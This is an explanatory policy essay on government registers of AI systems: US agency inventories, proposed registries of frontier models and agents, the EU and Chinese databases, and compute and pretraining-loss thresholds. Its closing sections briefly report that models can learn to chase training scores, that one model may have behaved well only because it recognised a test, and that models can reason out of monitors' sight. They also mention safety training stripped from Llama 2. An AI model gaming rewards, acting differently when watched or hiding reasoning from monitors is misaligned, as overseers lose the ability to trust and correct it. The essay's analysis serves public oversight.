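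The first is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority and reported six meetings. It named caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants. None of the documents mentions participation by the families whose records the tool uses. The documents also omit the objection, which researchers heard from affected families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

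Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a council vote. In 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that a majority-Black city was using a technology that majority-white cities were banning. Councillor James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology, but let the police bypass the council in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define.

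Detroit fits the theory less well than Pandey and Saxena suggest. Petty's objection entered the public record, and the council heard it and voted the other way. Her side lost a political argument, whereas the filtering they describe happens when a form has no place to record the argument. Allegheny is better evidence of that filtering.

Oakland partly avoided this problem. Its surveillance ordinance bars the city council from approving a new technology until it has considered the advice of a civilian Privacy Advisory Commission and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: a power to refuse that existed before any consultation began, a reviewing body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports. Residents had won these through years of organising. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and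 a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

All of this comes from documents, which are weak evidence of influence. An official may have changed a system after hearing an objection that nobody wrote down, or may have recorded an objection and ignored it. Pandey and Saxena fairly reply that their claim is about the official record itself, but this leaves open how often the filtering changes a decision. Two researchers did the coding and settled their disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they had disagreed. They also chose three American cases with well-organised opponents, so Oakland's four features are a plausible but untested explanation of its success.

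### What outsiders have learned

Despite these faults, people outside the agencies have learned a lot from the US inventories. An early DHS update disclosed an ICE facial recognition system that the public had not known about, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security reveals new AI use cases*. A list can reveal things nobody would have thought to seek through a freedom-of-information request, which usually requires some idea of what to ask for. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that the department's 2024 inventory, which listed 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before, added detail to its existing privacy documents and cleared up inconsistencies in the previous list.

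Agencies also have to put their reasoning in writing. DHS listed ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, and argued that it wasn't high-impact because it only produces address data. FedScoop could then put that reasoning to a former OMB adviser, who found the entry "jarring". Blank answers are useful too. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* calculated that DHS did not say, for 63 percent of its uses, whether they involved personal data.

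The IRS list let GAO auditors see that at least six AI projects, from different vendors and spread over five business units, were all extracting data from paper tax forms. Each unit knew about its own project, but nobody was responsible for managing AI spending across the agency. The central list gave an overview that no single unit had, as Scott's critics say legibility can.

Congress also learned from a missing inventory. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Because the law required an inventory every year, GAO could show that the agency had broken it. The House later passed the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would make the agency report on its use of AI. By September, the agency's inspector general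 wanted its high-impact uses classified better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Journalists, auditors and legislators have time to compare files as part of their work. None of these examples involves someone who was harmed by an AI tool and used the inventory to challenge the decision. That person would need to know which tool the official used and how to appeal.

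### Permanent numbers and old versions

Several of the discoveries about DHS came from comparing one inventory with the previous one, and agencies could make such comparisons much easier. Das and colleagues propose giving every use a permanent public number and keeping old answers visible, with dates, after an agency revises them. Under their proposal, OMB would publish a log of changed questions. Whenever a use moved into or out of the high-impact class, the agency would state who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Public files would also distinguish between unanswered questions, questions that no longer apply, pending updates and answers withheld by law.

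That last proposal would have helped with Veterans Affairs, which completed its safeguard answers for most uses after the April 2026 deadline and moved the rest into categories that didn't require them. In the consolidated OMB file, both groups of uses could still look like blanks. The proposal would also help in Canada, which plans to replace its register with a second one by the end of 2026, and in Germany, where two platforms keep no earlier versions of their entries.

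These changes seem to take little work compared with collecting the answers, but someone would have to decide what each number stands for. The IRS built a tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to pick out taxpayers they suspect of underpaying. All three uses share one entry. GAO wanted them listed separately because the risks may differ between groups of taxpayers, but IRS officials disagreed, saying the goal is similar in each case. If entries are defined this way, even a perfect version history could show a single unchanged entry while the tool spread to new groups of people.

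## What would a state learn from a register of companies' models and agents?

The IRS left ID.me's identity checks off its list because officials did not know the company used AI. A register based on developers' answers avoids this problem, because developers know which models they have trained. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for registering AI agents as well as companies' most advanced models.

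Hadfield takes the idea of legibility from Scott, but argues that courts and regulators need it. Her examples include the surnames that China's Qin dynasty imposed in the fourth century BCE, the identification numbers on cars, and the American registers of pesticides and medical devices. She mentions that official land maps replaced local knowledge and overlapping uses, but doesn't treat this as a warning. That omission matters little for large AI developers, but she also leaves out Scott's other worry about what officials do with a list once they have it.

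She thinks the need is recent. Before 2022, most AI did one job inside a bank, a hospital or a car, and regulators could find it through the business that used it. Newer large models can do many kinds of work, and even their developers can't fully explain how they work. Companies also keep their methods secret. Officials can crash-test a car or read the patent on an invention, but they can't rebuild a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Governments therefore know mostly what developers have chosen to tell them.

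### What developers would disclose

The proposal dates from July 2023, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, asked governments to register models above a threshold set slightly beyond the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hadfield was an independent policy adviser to OpenAI at the time, Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court judge, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They chose the threshold, which could use training compute as one measure, to mark the limit of officials' knowledge rather than to estimate where danger begins.

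A developer would report the model's number of parameters, the compute and data used to train it, and where the data came from. It would also describe the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to hand over the model or the data files, pass any test, or meet any standard, but it would face penalties for incomplete or false answers.

Only the government would see what companies report. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see commercial details that the public does not. Developers can only guess what their rivals are building, so the registry's staff would have a view across the industry that nobody has now. If one company reported a dangerous ability, officials could ask the others whether they had tested for it.

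Outside readers found faults in the US inventories, but they couldn't check a confidential register, a drawback that Hadfield doesn't dwell on. The register's accuracy would depend on the expertise of its own staff, which Hadfield hopes the register will create.

The most valuable information in a register, what developers know about their models' risks, is also the hardest to check. An inspector can roughly confirm a compute figure from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but needs internal documents or staff testimony to find out what a developer knew. Having to report risks might also discourage companies from testing for them, since a company has no results to report from a test it never ran. Hadfield expects the opposite, that having to file will make companies keep better track of their own models. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends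 on whether officials ask about the tests that a company did not run.

### Buyers and the off switch

Both versions of the proposal would make it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to sell one. Business customers would have to check that a model's registration was valid. Hadfield compares them to employers, who can face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee has permission to work. Developers would then register to keep their customers, and the government would not have to search for offenders itself. A foreign developer beyond the reach of the country's courts would still lose its buyers there.

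The same check creates what Hadfield calls an off switch. If officials suspend a registration, every business that checks it must stop using the model. Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet, and Hadfield suggests that software might check the registration at every request. A suspension would then take effect almost immediately, but an attack on the registry's computers could stop every business that relied on a registered model. A daily check would reduce that risk, but suspensions would take longer to reach businesses.

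The power to suspend a registration also changes what kind of law this is, because it lets officials take a product off the market even though developers need no approval to register. A statute would have to specify what evidence justifies a suspension, how long it lasts and who hears the appeal. Officials would probably hesitate to use the power except in the clearest emergencies, because suspending a model that thousands of companies have built into their products would stop all of those products.

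### Finding who answers for an agent

Hadfield makes a separate argument for registering agents, which concerns courts more than regulators. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. To make the money, an agent might commission market research, sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices. If it broke a supply contract, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

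An agent's supplier may have no way to find the person who gave the agent its instructions, even though that is the obvious person for a register to name. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator still stopped for users to enter their names and card details, but an agent that works alone for days may not reveal who instructed it.

American states have long required a company doing business there to name someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf and to give an address. A customer with a complaint can look up this entry instead of tracing the shareholders. Hadfield wants AI agents to have a similar public and lasting identity. If the law makes the user or the developer liable, the entry would name that person or company. She also thinks legislators may eventually let agents own property, sue and be sued in their own names. An agent would then need assets or insurance as well as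 an entry, because otherwise someone who won a case against it could collect little.

The register of agents has to be public, unlike the one for models, because the people who need it have no prior connection to the agent. Private schemes could identify agents to their members, but they can't help an outsider whom an agent has harmed. Officials could also cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law, and anyone dealing with it would have to stop.

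The comparison with companies works well for liability but less well for numbers, because founding a company takes some paperwork and the company usually lasts for years, while one user can start a thousand copies of an agent and close them an hour later. It would be more practical to register the operator and number each copy under that entry than to register every copy. A supplier who gets an ordinary email from an agent also has no reason to ask for a registration number. The duty to check therefore works only if agents have to identify themselves, and a dishonest operator will tell its agent not to.

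### A minimal register

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turn the 2023 idea into a detailed registration form. Hadfield is a co-author, so the paper develops the proposal more than it independently supports it. Under their plan, developers would report almost entirely things they already know, and would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard. They would have to register a model before releasing it to the public and confirm or correct its entry twice a year.

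A model would qualify for the register by exceeding any one of several thresholds. The proposal's example thresholds are 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word), and 10¹² parameters in active use. A model trained mainly on data about a dangerous subject, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, would qualify at 10²³ operations. The numbers are meant to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation.

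The form includes a compute figure accurate to within 10 percent and a data total accurate to within 5 percent. It also covers security, test results, the model's purposes and how the developer watches for problems after release. The description of the design should let an expert tell the model from similar ones but not copy it. McKernon and colleagues list the origin of training data in their summary, but their detailed recommendations warn that developers would resist disclosing it and leave it out at first. Hadfield's later version includes it. A register without this information would be easier to pass into law, but officials would learn nothing from the register about copyright or private data.

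Developers release so many variants of their models that a full register entry for each would be unmanageable. By September 2024, at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues propose letting a developer register a family of models, described by its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20 percent in size, compute or training data. Otherwise the developer would report only its name.

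If the rule compares each version with the one before it, a developer could make each version 15 percent larger than the last and never reach the 20 percent threshold. After three steps, the model would be 52 percent larger than the one in the full entry. Measuring from the last full entry would close this gap. A harder problem is that a developer can greatly change a model's abilities with further training that adds little compute. McKernon and colleagues therefore add a 20 percent rule for scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but they also say that reliable tests of that sort did not yet exist.

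### Doubts about all four tools

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether each tool would reduce the harm that prompted it and whether it would damage something else people value, and they doubt that any of them would work as simply as supporters expect. Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, so at least one of the people behind the 2023 proposal took its difficulties seriously.

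Disclosure here means telling the public. In experiments, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and the people they advised felt less able to refuse it. Detailed paperwork for each release could also slow the updates that fix a model's faults.

Their best evidence on registration comes from medicine. American law requires researchers to report the results of clinical trials to a federal database, with fines that can reach thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. A legal duty to report, even with large potential fines, therefore doesn't guarantee a complete register. Hadfield's buyer checks might work better, because companies that don't register would risk losing customers, a pressure that researchers who report trials late don't face. But a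 buyer can confirm only that an entry exists, not that it is true.

Guha and colleagues also worry about the number of models a register might have to cover, noting that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than 120,000. A register of frontier models would cover only a tiny fraction of these, but volume would again be a concern if small models keep improving and officials have to lower the threshold to keep up. Developers might also adjust a model so that it doesn't meet the rules' criteria, much as Nvidia designed slower chips to stay below American export limits.

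Guha and colleagues also see benefits in registration. Hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. A register gives each model a fixed name, so officials can tell whether two accounts of an accident concern the same model. Guha and colleagues suggest making developers register their tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials, which would make it harder to hide a bad result.

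Licensing goes further than registration because it makes the activity illegal until an official approves it. It requires standards for a technology with almost unlimited uses, and it may protect large companies from new competitors. Auditing is considered effective, but it is expensive and auditors have to stay independent of the companies they examine. An accurate register would also need some auditing, so registration would cost more than it seems.

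Their main example was biological weapons. They argued that chatbots added little to the risk, since Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots gave in a 2023 classroom exercise. That exercise is very weak evidence about the models of 2026. Their advice to consider controlling dangerous materials directly still makes sense, whatever the models can do.

### The European database

The European Union's AI Act created a different kind of register, which lists AI systems by purpose. The law treats certain uses as high-risk, including some in education, law enforcement and migration. Before a company can sell a system for one of these uses, it must register itself, as the "provider", and the system. The first fields on the form, copied in Statewatch's *Annex II*, are for the provider's name, address and contact details.

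Public bodies that use such a system must also register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. A private employer that uses the same system to sort job applications does not have to register. The public can search most of the database, but only certain national authorities can see the entries for some security-related uses. Systems that help run water, gas or electricity supplies are registered in national databases instead.

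A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human decision. A system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. The provider makes and documents this judgement itself, and must still register the system using a shorter form.

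The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that duty, calling these entries crucial for public accountability, but removed two fields from the shorter form: the summary of why the provider considered the system not high-risk, and the list of member countries where it was on sale. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public can no longer see any of the provider's reasoning. Without the list of countries, an official in Portugal can't tell from an entry whether the system is on sale there, and so whether to ask for the assessment.

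The 2026 regulation also postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk, so the database will have little to record before then. One cause was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament has since updated. This supports Hadfield's case for separating registration from other duties, since a register that only collects information can start before the standards are ready.

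Officials will learn from the database who sells which system for which purpose. They will learn much less about the general-purpose models those systems are built on, because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model registers the tool, not the model. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory. Such a directory is modest but useful, because a person harmed by a system needs to know whom to contact.

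### China's filings

China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. It covers algorithms that generate content and those with what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Providers must file their name, the algorithm's field of use and an assessment of their own risks within ten days of launch. McKernon and colleagues say the registry exists mainly to manage public opinion and prevent social disruption.

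Chatbots and other generative services face a stricter procedure. China's 2023 rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. Before launching such a service to the public, a provider has to test it and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator counted 302 generative services that had completed this filing by the end of 2024.

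For the tests, a 2024 security standard requires a provider to compile a bank of at least 2,000 questions and sample 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, a pass mark that Hadfield cites as an example of a government telling companies exactly what to do. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a second set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything political.

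Chinese officials therefore learn a good deal about how a model handles sensitive questions in a test its developer prepared for, but less about what the model can do. McKernon and colleagues found that none of the registers they reviewed, including China's, gave governments adequate information about capabilities, compute or security. Although China's procedure is called registration, it is a form of licensing in the sense that Guha and colleagues use, because a company must complete the filing before launch and can fail the test.

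### Downloads and weekly updates

Hadfield's off switch works best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers and does not change. Open-weight models are harder to switch off because anyone can download their parameters and run them. If officials suspended one, websites could remove it and cloud companies could refuse to run it. But a business with its own copy sends no requests to anyone, so no automatic check would stop it. The business would stop using the model only if it chose to comply or an inspector intervened, and criminals and users abroad would carry on.

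A model is harder to suspend when its weights are open, because users can retrain it and share the result under a new name. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose makers easily removed its safety training. A suspension would have to cover such modified copies, and somebody would have to prove which model each one came from.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check that a model it downloads for its own use is registered. She set open-weight models aside because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside her definition of the frontier. That reason no longer holds, because the best open-weight models are now far more capable than GPT-4 was and trail the leading closed models by only months. The useful time to act on these models is before release, but a register that only collects information gives officials no power to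 delay a release, even if the entry alarms them.

If a developer changes a model every week under one name, it still controls every copy and can switch the model off within minutes, but officials may not know what they are switching off. Hadfield mentions in a footnote that an outsider testing a model through an API can't easily tell whether the developer has changed it, or which of several models answered a given question. A buyer who checked the register would see a valid registration throughout, just as one unchanged entry covered the IRS tool while it spread to new groups of taxpayers.

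Developers could attach a digital fingerprint of the parameters to each version of a model and return it with every answer. The fingerprint changes completely when a single parameter changes, so officials would know that the model was different, but not whether the difference mattered. It would not reflect changes to the filters and hidden instructions around the model, which can also alter its behaviour. The registry would have to keep old versions available for testing, because otherwise the model responsible for an accident might be gone before officials finished investigating.

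## Does training compute still pick out the models that matter?

A register of frontier models needs a rule for which models to include. Most laws that single out advanced AI set a threshold of training compute above which duties apply.

Compute suited regulators when they began drafting these rules in 2023. It is a single number that anyone can compare, and developers know it roughly before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. Officials can therefore learn of a model during training, before anyone can test the finished product. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which could not afford to cross it. Compute is useful for this purpose only if it is related to what models can do, and for years models trained with more of it were usually more capable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) still described compute as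 a useful proxy for capability, citing its link with scores on standard tests.

### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives a rough total for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. In many recent models, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and N then counts only those.

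Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is just above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but about an eighth of the 10²⁶ in American state laws. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

An inspector can check a reported compute total against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 35 days to perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that ran the chips for that long but reported half that total would have to explain how it used them for the other two and a half weeks.

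The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. This also uses compute, and how much depends on the number of attempts the developer runs, so an outsider who knows only N and D will underestimate the total.

### From one order to several laws

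President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. McKernon and colleagues later proposed the same two thresholds for their register. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that year, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but a year later he signed a lighter law that also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

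| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Report on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Obtain export licences for closed models' parameters | Dropped May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Duties began August 2025 |
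| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Due to take effect January 2027 |

These totals do not all include the same work. The EU Act counts computing used to generate artificial training data, while California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not artificial data. A developer that uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one could therefore report a higher total to the EU than to California.

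The EU threshold also allows exceptions. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

The US government has no equivalent threshold in force. In July 2026 it was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release, but the definition of a frontier model was still an open question, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted used the same number. When the draft circulated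 in October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic promised to revise the bill. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) attributes that promise to a different complaint, from safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

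### Too many models and too few

Sacks has a point about numbers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, and only two with more than 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. They assumed that total AI computing would grow about 4.1 times a year, that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release, and that this share would be divided among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

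Epoch AI used a different method and expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 estimate ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Neither forecast directly gives the number of models that regulators would oversee. Both leave out many lesser-known models, and Epoch AI counts a model and its retrained variants as one, but the EU would not regulate a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe.

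Most models above a fixed compute threshold will soon be ordinary. Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest models in three years would use 64 to 125 times as much compute as the largest today, while the threshold would stay the same. Officials would then spend most of their time on models that are already familiar.

Training compute can also miss models that matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without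 ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

In a reply on backslashN's page, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If so, the American threshold still covers the best models but misses the tier just below. California's law does not require a release report for a model in that tier, although Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The forecasts extrapolate from outside estimates of this kind, so the large increase in models above the thresholds may come later than predicted.

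Better algorithms explain how a model can be so capable with so little compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many different tests into a single scale of capability, which let them compare models released years apart. They estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. The time until it needs only 10²⁵ is the t that satisfies

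6ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. After that, developers could reach today's 10²⁶ capability without crossing even the EU threshold. The answer depends heavily on the rate: a threefold yearly gain would give 25 months, and a tenfold gain exactly 12.

Some of the gain may also be unavailable to smaller training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little at small scale but a lot at large scale. In his invented example, a method that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations makes it only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. An estimate based on the largest models could therefore be too optimistic about smaller ones. But the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is small compared with the one in his example, so this probably adds months rather than many years to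 the calculation.

A training total also leaves out the computing used to run a model. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) warned that most planned laws assumed better models would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Users who pay for different amounts of reasoning can get very different results from the same model, even though its training total does not change.

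Kaplan's disclosure is not evidence that developers deliberately keep models under 10²⁶, as French firms kept their staff at 49. Such bunching would put models just below the threshold, but Anthropic says many of its models used considerably less. Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, and a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to ask for a lower one. Still, Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't rule out that one or two stopped at 9 × 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning say their forecast might be too high because rules could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but they don't report observing this.

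### A limit on loss instead

If efficiency is the problem, one answer is to measure the result of pretraining instead of the compute used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Developers would adopt shared limits on pretraining loss, along with other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. The proposal is for an agreement between AI companies, not a state rule, but a government looking for a replacement for compute would probably consider the same measure.

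Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60 percent has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

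OpenAI published the loss of its models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68.

That range may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), at the independent evaluator METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the faster rate continues, loss will fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the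 philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the pattern is false.

Pachocki's measure, loss, reflects better algorithms, which a compute total does not. It also doesn't run out of difficult questions as ordinary tests do, and a developer can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own figures in reply, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a poor limit.

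He objects mainly that it misses reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
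| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company used its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's public index supports Kaplan's view that later training is important. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

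These examples come from a period when pretraining hardly improved and reinforcement learning was advancing quickly. Anthropic's newer models fit Pachocki's case better. Across Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248, 0.243 and then 0.237, while capability rose from 169.9 to 174.6, 177.4 and then 179.4. Loss put the four models in the right order but was a poor measure of how much they differed in capability. The first drop in loss, of only 0.002, came with a gain of 4.7 points, and the last, of 0.006, came with a gain of 2. An agreement that set a limit based on loss to prevent a particular ability could easily set it several months of progress too high or too low.

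Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. A developer facing this limit would want its model to look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual example of Goodhart's law. It could change how it ends pretraining, train for a slightly different goal, or let the format of the test data differ from what the model has learned. After reinforcement learning, the model might be just as good. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse, whereas to get a low capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

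Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to chase the score by any means. To support his objection, he published the results of automated audits of four models that went through later training together. The models with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

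This is weak evidence for the conclusion. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining, not the amount of reinforcement learning, whereas the worry is about a small model given a great deal of reinforcement learning. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining brings its own danger, because as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. He expects monitors to improve along with the models, but gives no measurements to support this.

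### A qualified defence

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, accept much of this criticism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but still favour a limit. As an extreme example of manipulation, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a developer can have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

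Larsen and colleagues worry more that developers could keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, without using them in a large training run. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could then jump almost to where they would have been anyway. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised the same concern. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI lets unused progress build up, and that this does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. They would also restrict the algorithmic research itself.

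They partly agree with Kaplan about reinforcement learning. They think it's plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then get around the limit. But they treat this as a reason to add more limits rather than reject the first one. That is fair as long as companies don't use an agreement on loss as an excuse to avoid anything stricter.

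The proposal also lacks an independent body to compare and check companies' figures. Pachocki lists comparison between companies as one of its difficulties, while Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test set. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and these evaluators could measure an unreleased model's loss themselves. An official who received only the reported figure could check much less, because confirming it requires access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and a test the developer has not prepared for.

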